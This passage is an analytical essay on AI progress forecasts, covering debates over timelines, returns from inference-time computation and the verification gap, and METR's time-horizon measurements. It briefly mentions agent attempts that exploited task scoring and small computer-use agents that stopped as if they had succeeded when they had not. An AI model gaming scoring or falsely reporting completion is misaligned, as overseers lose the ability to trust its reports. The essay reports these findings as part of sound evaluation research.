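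In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel asks why models have improved so slowly at using computers, even though success is easy to check. He concludes that fast progress also requires a task to be "grindable", meaning that thousands of copies can attempt it at once from an identical starting point. A developer can give a thousand agents the same faulty program, but Amazon will detect and block a thousand agents going through the same checkout, and building imitation websites takes a lot of labour. Optimists reply that a long enough input could hold a record of an employee's first six months. That would help with facts and instructions, but it is less clear that a model can acquire a skill by rereading its own mistakes.

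Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected it by 2030 and possibly in 2027. He cites METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic, along with figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on how much of their research now uses AI. He gives more space to mathematics, where models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 but OpenAI was claiming to have solved a Millennium Prize problem by autumn 2026.

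Whether AI progress in mathematics carries over to AI research depends on what each field is for. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, wrote that there was "very little evidence" that AI systems could ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but argues that it matters much less in AI research. Mathematicians want understanding, and a long list of settled conjectures is a poor substitute for it. An AI company mostly wants a recipe that trains better models, whether or not anyone understands why it works. Many advances also come from very persistent work combining known ideas, and Patel reports Douglas's view that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier from parts they already had.

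Patel still thinks that current models lack the ability to learn on the job, but he has changed his date because he now expects automated researchers to find out how to build models that can. In his reply to critics, he predicts that these researchers will make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that turning a vague goal into a score that nobody can game is most of the work. Patel answered with several existing scores, such as prediction error on unseen text or the speed at which a model masters a new video game. He added that methods developed for one task can work for others, citing the transformer, which researchers invented for translation and which also worked for images.

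His own point about grindability is a problem here. Prediction error is easy to measure, but it is a poor measure of whether a system can learn a job. Testing whether a system improves over six months at work is simple but takes six months. Automated researchers would have to rely on quicker tests, such as new games, and hope that success at those carries over to jobs.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that skill in one field carries over far to others. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, he asks whether intelligence consists of a few general ways to learn or a large library of particular methods. He argues that a country could not get rich by training everyone in mathematics, because too little of that skill helps with other work. If he is right, an AI that transformed AI research would still have to learn law, nursing management and video editing more or less separately. Patel's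 new forecast would look wrong if AI did most of the checkable research at a leading company for a year or two and the resulting models were still no better at learning an unfamiliar job.

### Why progress might be slow even if nothing is missing

In a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord said he expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", partly because of the cost of scaling up reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning takes up 1% of a training budget, increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total cost, but when it takes up half, the same increase makes the total five and a half times larger. Developers were therefore able to make several large increases at little extra cost, and can't do so again. Ord has raised similar doubts about the cost of inference.

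*AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* cites Ord's estimate that scaling up reinforcement learning by the same factor again would take a million data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year, for what the essay calls a modest gain. The estimate assumes that the method remains as inefficient as it was in 2025. Better algorithms and chips would reduce the cost, but the reduction would have to be enormous to make such an increase affordable. Ord's forecast will be wrong if models improve as quickly in 2027 and 2028 as they did in 2026 without a steeper rise in spending.

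In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. An invention has to become a product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to reorganise around it. Factories gained little when owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came much later, after owners had rebuilt factories around many small motors. Each stage limits how fast AI can spread, and a more capable model removes only some of those limits. A hospital still needs evidence that a system is safe, someone to take responsibility for its errors, and staff who have learned when to overrule it.

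In his ICML 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also expects the jobs of the future to be radically different, so "normal" doesn't mean that little will change.

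This is mainly a theory of AI's effects, so someone could accept all of it and still expect TED-AI in 2028. It also applies least to AI companies, which can adopt their own tools as soon as they finish them because they have no regulator to persuade and few old habits to overcome. Slow institutions would therefore do little to delay the automation of AI research. It would be strong evidence against the theory if hospitals, courts and tax offices handed over whole jobs to AI within a year or two of a model first being able to do them.

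So far the economic record supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, the commentator Richard Hanania grants that people who predicted rapid gains in ability were right, which makes the missing growth and job losses more puzzling to him. Hanson's *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* points out that coders' total pay has not noticeably risen, as he would expect if AI had made them much more productive. That test isn't decisive, since AI that replaces coders could raise output while their total pay stays flat. Naam (2026) says in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the research tasks models complete within AI companies are far shorter than benchmark trends imply.

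Most of the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also expect AGI to take a long time. Their median date is 2050, and the superforecasters' is 2047, but both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80%. Accounting for the other 20% moves the date by which they give AGI a 50% chance to the late 2050s, according to a rough calculation from their published range. The 2050 median doesn't show why they expect a long wait, because someone who thinks an ingredient is missing and someone who expects slow, costly progress could both give that date. The survey also predates the autumn's results in mathematics.

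### From what systems lack to what methods cannot do

People who argue that an ingredient is missing often reason that because current systems lack X, the methods that built them cannot produce X. That doesn't follow without some reason to think that taking those methods further would not produce X. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems from high-school mathematics competitions. A year later, with more reinforcement learning and inference-time compute, they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

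Sometimes there is a good reason to think that scaling won't supply a missing ability. A model whose parameters never change after training cannot store a lesson in them, so bigger models of that kind will never learn in Karpathy's sense. The necessary data may also not exist. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* gives the example of psychotherapy, where privacy keeps almost every session unrecorded, so a method that needs thousands of times more examples than a human trainee has little data to learn from. Another good reason would be that an ability has stayed flat over several generations of models while computation grew a hundredfold.

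The step fails when the only evidence is that nobody has seen X yet. The same essay claimed that language models had not produced a correct and novel idea in any scientific or academic field, and expressed doubt that a millionfold increase in data and computation would change that. A year later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. CzechCrunch's *Atomová bomba je proti tomu domácí úkol* reports that the proof is about 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The community that maintains Lean's mathematical library confirmed that it proves the original statement without hidden assumptions, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the check.

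Alpöge took part in the work, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. No human yet understands why the theorem is true, and a critic could still say that the proof's 17 million lines don't amount to an idea. But if a system can settle the Riemann hypothesis without having ideas in the critic's sense, then lacking them is less of a limit than it sounded. Patel argues similarly against Ord, noting that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem "without the ability to ask powerful questions".

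The step can also fail because the harness supplies what the model lacks. A language model can't reliably check a long proof by itself, but an agent can call a proof checker. A harness may also make up for the lack of continual learning, since an agent can keep notes and read them before each task even though its parameters stay fixed. Notes work well for a client's address or a rule about file names, but they may work badly for something like an editor's sense of timing, which people can often show but not describe. Karpathy's objection is therefore sound for the model on its own, but whether it applies to the agent is unsettled.

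## What more computation at inference buys and costs

Since 2024, researchers have measured how much a fixed model improves when it gets more computation. The improvement depends on how the model uses the computation and, even more, on whether anything can check its answers.

### Three ways to spend computation on a task

A model given a hard competition problem in mathematics can write one long chain of reasoning, in which it tries an approach, finds a mistake and goes back. Each step can build on all the earlier ones, but an early mistake can also spoil the rest of the chain.

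Alternatively, the model can attempt the problem fifty times in parallel. The software chooses each token with some randomness, so the attempts differ, and a verifier or a majority vote then selects one answer. This often uses more tokens than a single chain but can take less time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* that parallel attempts could reach the same accuracy on a set of mathematics problems 1.6 times faster than one longer chain.

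A search guided by a verifier combines the two by checking solutions before they are complete. In beam search, the model might write sixteen possible first steps. The verifier scores them, the software keeps the best four, and the model writes four continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are finished. The verifier is usually a process reward model, a neural network that estimates the chance that the model will reach the right answer from a partial solution. Developers can train one by having the model finish the solution many times from each step and recording how often the answer is right.

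*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of scaling from test-time learning, in which the system keeps some of what it gained. With scaling alone, a model that needs $1,000 of computation to solve a problem today will need about as much for a similar problem tomorrow.

### Why the gains depend on checking

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so its chance of at least one success is

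1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in 50 independent attempts.

Something still has to find that answer among the fifty. If a verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, many of the answers it accepts will be wrong. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 50 are right and 950 are wrong, so it accepts the 50 right answers and 95 wrong ones. Only about 34% of the accepted answers are right. More attempts don't improve this figure, because they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion.

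A better verifier makes accepted answers more reliable. If it accepted only 1% of wrong answers, an accepted answer would be right 84% of the time. But on a problem so hard that only one attempt in a thousand succeeds, that would fall to 9%. Harder problems therefore need stricter checks. A proof checker is strict enough for almost any number of attempts, but nothing comparable exists for a legal strategy or a research plan. With majority voting, more attempts can make a wrong answer more likely to win, as when 5% of attempts give the right answer and 20% make the same mistake.

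Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the effect with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, using "coverage" to mean the share of problems with at least one right attempt. On 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a coverage of 82.9% after 100 attempts and 98.44% after 10,000. But when majority voting or a reward model picked the answer, the best success rate rose only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range. The selection methods thus missed available right answers to more than half the problems. Better selection was probably possible. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning that had reached right answers on an easier benchmark and found over 90% of them sound, so a good verifier would have had sound reasoning to recognize.

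More attempts fixed more software problems when tests could check the results. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, with one attempt each, and 56% with 250. Five attempts per problem with this model also fixed more than one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost $10.80 in total instead of $51. But the tests were sometimes unreliable. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, they gave different results when run again on the same fix. In a set of programming contest problems, the tests for 35 of 122 problems rejected solutions that the dataset listed as correct.

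The formula also overestimates the gain from repetition on SWE-bench Lite if p is the average success rate. Some faults are easy for the model and others are almost impossible, and repetition helps little with those. If every fault had a 15.9% chance of a fix on each attempt, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. When p is zero, 1 − (1 − p)^k is zero for any number of attempts. Brown and colleagues found that Pythia, an older family of models, solved none of the programming-contest problems even in 10,000 attempts.

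This mixture of difficulties explains why researchers usually plot the gains against the logarithm of computation. Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of problems, which the model solves on 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of attempts. Ten attempts per problem give a coverage of 19%, a hundred give 43%, a thousand give 68% and ten thousand give 91%. Each tenfold increase adds about 24 points, so coverage rises steadily on a logarithmic chart. But the first of those gains takes 90 extra attempts per problem, and the last takes 9,000.

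In the other major study of 2024, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues compared ways of using computation at inference to find which works best. They gave a version of Google's PaLM 2 model 500 MATH problems and sorted these into five levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search got worse with more computation, apparently because it found solutions that the verifier scored highly for the wrong reasons, some ending in repetitive, empty steps and others stopping after a step or two. On the next two levels, beam search beat the simpler method of sampling complete solutions and choosing the best. On the hardest level, no method made much progress.

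Snell and colleagues also trained a model to revise its own answers. Revision helped on average, but about 38% of right answers became wrong at the next revision, so the model still needed a way to pick the best version. Choosing the method based on each problem's difficulty matched or nearly matched ordinary sampling with about a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts per problem.

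They then compared extra inference with extra pretraining, using the same total computation. On problems that the model sometimes solved, extra inference could substitute for a model about 14 times larger. On the hardest problems, extra pretraining worked better. These models are long out of date, so the scores matter less than the pattern, which is that extra inference made existing ability more dependable but did little where the model had almost none.

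### Tests with newer models and agents

In a much broader test, the UK AI Security Institute ran six models from three generations, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on five benchmarks (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When the model's input grew too long, the harness replaced older parts with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per task. In half the runs it received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

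The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above its usual level, then compares one long run with ten shorter runs with the same total budget.

| Benchmark | Budget in tokens, usual and raised | Gain in points | Solved in one long run | Solved in at least one of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million, 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
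| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000, 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million, 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million, 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000, 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small partly because the budgets were already large. The FrontierMath result comes from only twelve problems and varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also had results for ten models on 71 hacking exercises, and every model was still improving at 50 million tokens.

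Without feedback, more than 90% of runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens. Feedback made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the harness reported whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when it didn't. That feedback amounts to a perfect verifier, which a person with an unanswered question doesn't have.

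The scoring is also generous, because a run counts as a success if any of its answers was right, even if the model could not identify which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that another language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers, so a better harness may fix part of the problem.

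Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) got more discouraging results in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*. They tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on long tasks in coding, web search, reasoning and tool use. Whenever an agent tried to finish before using a fixed budget, the harness prompted it to continue. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell, and on some tasks it fell from the start. Agents lost right answers they had found with smaller budgets.

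Li and colleagues define the "scaling plateau" as the point where a larger budget no longer brings a statistically significant gain. They run the same tasks at each budget, calculate how much each task's result changes at the next budget up, and test whether the average change is reliably above zero. For the model Qwen3-235B on search tasks, gains were significant up to 112,000 tokens, but not from 112,000 to 128,000. They ran each of the 189 tasks only once per budget, so they could have missed a small real improvement. Scores rose when the agent summarised its progress or took advice from GPT-5, but the plateau remained.

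Running four attempts in parallel instead of one raised the share of tasks with at least one success by about half, but the agents often failed to pick the successful attempt. Li and colleagues call this the "verification gap". GPT-5, acting as an outside judge, generally did worse than the agents did at judging their own work. However, one measure behind this comparison is lenient because it counts only the share of correct attempts that an agent approves, so an agent that approved everything would get a perfect score. The gap remained when agents had to choose one attempt by comparing pairs.

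These two studies conflict less than they seem to. McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for a right answer at any point in a run, so running longer could never lower the score. Li and colleagues scored the agent's final result, which could get worse in a longer run. Li and colleagues also tested older models and left out methods that compress the context so that the agent can keep working. McFadyen and colleagues' figures are closer to what a model can do with a reliable checker, while Li and colleagues' are closer to what a user gets without one.

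*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (Lee and Choi, July 2026) reports tests of four small open models on 361 tasks that involved operating a computer from screenshots. Letting the models take 100 steps instead of 15 barely raised success for most of them. Fewer runs hit the step limit, but more ended with the agent stopping as if it had succeeded when it hadn't. Average success rose from about 18% when the agents could not see earlier screenshots to nearly 29% when they could see four, then slipped to 27% with eight. Larger models may judge their own progress better, so these figures are weak evidence about Astra or Fable. Stopping too early is another example of the verification gap, because an agent has to recognise that it isn't finished before it can use the remaining steps.

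McFadyen and colleagues' comparison across model generations is more informative about the route to AGI. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early as computation increased, while later ones mostly kept improving. Newer models solved harder tasks and were more reliable. They also gained less from parallel attempts, and on FrontierMath GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. How much a model can gain from more computation at inference therefore depends on how developers trained it. These results fit better with the view that scaling all the methods together might be enough for AGI than with the view that today's models only need more time.

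### Did recent progress come from training or from costlier use?

Toby Ord thinks that much of the recent progress comes from paying more for every answer. His *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) divides the improvement from reinforcement learning into how much better the model does with the same amount of reasoning and how much it gains by reasoning for longer. On the hardest MATH problems, Ord attributes 6 points to the first part and 28 points, or 82% of the total, to the second, which required chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long. He estimates that longer reasoning accounts for 63% and 92% of the improvement on the other two benchmarks he examined.

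Inference costs recur with every task. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) concludes that reinforcement learning scales "surprisingly poorly". It improves answers of a fixed length somewhat, but in Ord's view not enough to drive progress. Since the growth of pretraining has also stalled, he expects more of the remaining gains to come from inference, and AGI to take longer.

Reinforcement learning taught the model to use the extra length, as Ord himself says, so the gain needed both the training and the length. The 82% therefore doesn't mean that the earlier model would have gained 28 points just by writing 30 times as much. Ord's division is most useful for predicting the cost of using a model, and less useful for deciding whether training still works.

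Ord also warns against reading too much into developers' charts. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, an essay in his series, points out that repeated guessing produces a nearly straight line on a logarithmic axis, as in the example with four groups of problems. OpenAI's chart for its first reasoning model, o1, showed such a line, so the chart alone could not show that o1 was doing anything cleverer than brute force, though Ord guesses that it was.

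In a February 2026 reply, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Epoch AI accepts much of Ord's analysis but disputes two of its conclusions. Epoch argues that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so a burden that looks heavy now may not last. It adds that the public data on scaling reinforcement learning is thin, and that developers have probably made the method much more efficient since o1 and its successor o3.

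McFadyen and colleagues' results give Epoch AI some support. On four of the six benchmarks where they compared token use, newer models used fewer output tokens to solve the tasks within their reach, which longer reasoning can't explain. On the other two, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, they found no clear change. But the newer and older models also differed in pretraining, so the comparison can't show how well reinforcement learning scales. Only developers have the data to settle that, and they publish little of it.

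### Falling prices and rising bills

There is strong evidence that a given level of AI performance gets cheaper over time. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and by much more for some tasks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds a remarkably fast fall, using a large set of current and historical prices for running benchmarks in mathematics, software engineering and other fields.

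Some of this fall may reflect competition rather than better technology. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, a post from October 2025, finds that prices fell considerably more slowly for models with open licences than for models overall. Proprietary models may have become cheaper partly because competition from cheap open models forced proprietary developers to accept lower margins, which can't keep shrinking indefinitely.

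Gundlach and colleagues add that much of the progress on benchmarks has required more expensive models. Bills can rise while prices fall, because users spend the savings on harder tasks. Suppose a result costs $1,000 today and the price falls tenfold each year. In two years it will cost $10, but a company that wants the best result may by then be spending $5,000 on a task no model can do today.

Epoch AI's reply is therefore more convincing about how long AGI would stay expensive than about when it will arrive. If the first system to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard of skill cost 500 times as much as human labour, it would exceed the institute's limit of five times, but with prices falling tenfold a year, it would meet that limit two years later. Cheaper inference also lets developers afford longer runs sooner, but that doesn't help if longer runs have stopped improving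 the result.

A bill for computation can also rise because models are doing larger tasks. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes measuring an AI's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task. If a one-hour task costs $3 of computation and a ten-hour task costs $30, both the bill and the value of the work have grown tenfold. On this definition, gains come from inference scaling only if they require a larger share of the human cost. In a related analysis, Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at METR's 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of the human cost, and that this share has not risen as the models have improved.

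This is a good answer to the fear that rising bills will soon make automation unaffordable. Its weak point is the 50% success rate. Suppose a task would take an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour, and the model makes an attempt for $30. Half the attempts fail, so each success costs $60 in computation. If someone has to spend an hour reviewing each attempt, each success also costs $200 in human time. Even free computation would only cut the total from $260 to $200. Reliable automatic tests would remove the need for human review and save the $200.

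Limited hardware might interrupt the fall in prices. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* warns that, on current trends, there will probably soon be a shortage of computing capacity for the long inputs that agents need. The shortage would raise the price of the best models, and everyday users would move to smaller ones that soon catch up. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate that memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once with leading models. If every task used a hundred parallel attempts, those agents could work on only 330,000 to 1.7 million tasks at a time.

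### What inference scaling can deliver alone

Because returns are logarithmic, spending more on inference is a poor deal when each extra point of accuracy is worth about the same, but it can be an excellent one when a single success is very valuable. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query can't. Open problems in mathematics fit this case well, since only one attempt has to succeed and software can check the proof. Such results are real achievements, but they come from the kind of work where inference scaling faces the fewest obstacles.

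An AGI would also have to do ordinary professional work, much of which has no easy and strict check. On such work, extra computation helps only as far as the model can recognise its own good answers, and the evidence so far suggests that models are much worse at recognising good answers than at producing them. The newest model in these studies dates from April 2026, so models' judgement may have improved since. But if today's models are to be enough for AGI, more computation would have to close this verification gap by itself, and in Li and colleagues' tests extra attempts often widened it.

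Inference scaling can do more when developers train models on its results. Niu and colleagues describe systems that learn from answers selected by a vote or a verifier. If fifty attempts produce one checked solution to a hard problem, the developer can train on it, and the next model may succeed in five attempts or one. The developer then does the extra computation once instead of on every use, which weakens Ord's argument wherever this works. But this too needs a good verifier. With the verifier that accepts 10% of wrong answers, about two thirds of the new training examples would be wrong.

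## How long a task agents can complete

Extra computation helps with a long task only if the agent can keep the work on track. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to express AI ability in terms of human ability. METR, where most of them worked, said in its announcement that agents often seemed to fail because they struggled to string many actions together, more than because they lacked the skill for any single step.

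### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people finish in one, two and four hours, the length is two hours, since the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4 is 2. METR uses an expert's estimate, or the time someone took while testing the task for faults, if it has no reliable human times.

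METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tests a model. Staff choose a harness and fix obvious problems on a small set of practice tasks, then give the agent six independent attempts at every task in a larger set. Software and human reviewers look for attempts that exploited the scoring, and METR rescores those.

The last step is a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of human time. For a task that takes a person time t, it can be written as

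p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))).

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is exactly one half when t equals h. The slope β determines how much the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. Suppose the best fit for a model is h = 12 hours and β = 0.7. Its 80% horizon is then about three hours, and its predicted chance of success falls to 20% at about 48 hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go. METR requires a task to be one coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that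 make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

### From GPT-4 to the November 2026 update

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded figures for most of the series. The remaining entry is Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
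| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

In METR's first series, published in March 2025, the length of task that agents could complete doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR released a larger suite with more long tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024 (METR, 2026). It warned that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks the suite contained. In March 2026, it corrected a statistical mistake, and the correction lowered some recent estimates.

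*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, introduces a new task suite, TH2, and reports the newest doubling time, 3.6 months. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if they double every seven months. January's doubling time was shorter, at 89 days, but METR changed the tasks in between, so the difference is poor evidence that progress has slowed.

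METR needed new tasks because the old ones had become too easy for the best models. To estimate a model's 50% point, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't. If a model still solves 60% of the longest tasks in the suite, its 50% point could be slightly beyond them or ten times further out, and METR can't tell which from the data. That is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR, whom Lee quotes. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on the 1.1 suite unreliable for the same reason.

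TH2 adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Progress on tasks that a program can check remained exponential, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. Kinniment and colleagues also report a new index, MCI, which they model separately from the time horizons.

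Longer tasks help, but their human times are harder to measure, because few professionals will spend weeks on a task just so that METR can time them. Even in the 1.1 suite, METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. If METR estimates two weeks for a task that would take a person one, a model that solves it gets credit for an extra doubling in task length.

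Other figures for the newest models come from indirect methods. In a chart reproduced by Naam, Benjamin Todd used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The estimate is valid only if the relationship between general benchmark scores and time horizons in older models still holds, so it is a forecast and shouldn't go into the table beside METR's measurements.

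Each entry in the table is a new model, tested with a harness that METR picked to suit it. The series therefore measures models and harnesses together, and cannot show how much of the growth came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better tools. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, suspects that code interpreters, verification and harnesses account for much of the recent growth. The series also doesn't show whether one of today's models could reach a much longer horizon without further training.

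### What the 80% horizon reveals about reliability

Toby Ord has proposed a simpler model of how success falls with length. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every stretch of a task, no matter how much it has already done. If it has a 50% chance of completing a task of length h, it has a 25% chance with a task twice as long and 12.5% with one three times as long. In general,

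success = 2^(−t/h),

which is also the formula for radioactive decay.

The model makes fast growth in time horizons seem less mysterious, because an agent can double its horizon by halving its rate of mistakes. An agent with a five-hour horizon fails 13% of one-hour tasks, and one with a ten-hour horizon fails 7%. That is a modest improvement for an employer who gives it only one-hour tasks, though METR's chart would show a doubling.

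Ord's formula also predicts the horizon at any other success rate from the 50% horizon, h, alone. At 80% success, it gives t = h × log₂(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original suite, so the formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR measured 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

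The prediction is also too high for other models. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives both horizons for GPT-5 on the same suite. METR's initial figures for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, come from the 1.1 suite and predate the March correction.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's formula | 80% horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
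| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 h 30 min | 4 h 40 min | 1 h 3 min |

Ord's formula gives Opus 4.5 a 94% chance of success on a 27-minute task. The model succeeded 80% of the time, so it failed about three times as often as predicted. For a 19-hour task, the formula gives a 6% chance, while a logistic curve through the model's two measured points gives 31%. Opus 4.5 was worse at short tasks than the formula predicts from its 50% horizon, and it may have been better at very long ones, but METR had so few very long tasks that the upper part of the curve is mostly extrapolation.

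A likely reason is that failures depend more on the particular task than on bad luck during an attempt. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an even chance of success, all six attempts would have given the same result on only about 3% of the tasks. The model consistently fails at some short tasks and can reliably complete some long ones.

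Someone who learns which kinds of task a model can handle may therefore get much better than 50% reliability from it on tasks at its 50% horizon. Running it again on the other kinds will mostly produce more failures. This fits the earlier finding that repeated attempts help little on problems a model has almost no chance of solving. Constant failure rates would have been more encouraging for people who think today's models need only more inference, because retries and checks can fix random slips.

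Part of the gap may come from the measurements. Errors in the human times put some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones, which flattens the fitted curve and lowers the 80% horizon. The logistic curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. A reanalysis discussed below found that this assumption fits poorly for tasks of up to half an hour.

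In 2025 the 50% horizon grew much faster than the 80% horizon. OpenAI's o3, released that April, had a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. By November, Opus 4.5 had tripled the 50% horizon but added only seven minutes to the 80% horizon. METR expects the two to follow similar trends over longer periods, and the 80% horizon caught up somewhat in 2026. Naam estimates that Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours. Ord's formula gives 5 hours 9 minutes for a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, which is the closest match so far. But 16 hours is only a lower limit for Mythos, and if the true value were 40 hours, the gap between the formula and the estimate would be as wide, proportionally, as it was for Opus 4.5.

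Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, and that a graph built on it does not address reliability at all. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result completely. The data constrain it so poorly that, for Opus 4.5, Ord's formula puts the 99% horizon at about four minutes, while the logistic curve through the two measured points puts it at about seven seconds. Neither is a believable measurement, so Marcus is right that the time-horizon series can't show whether an agent is dependable enough to work unsupervised.

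### What can distort the figure

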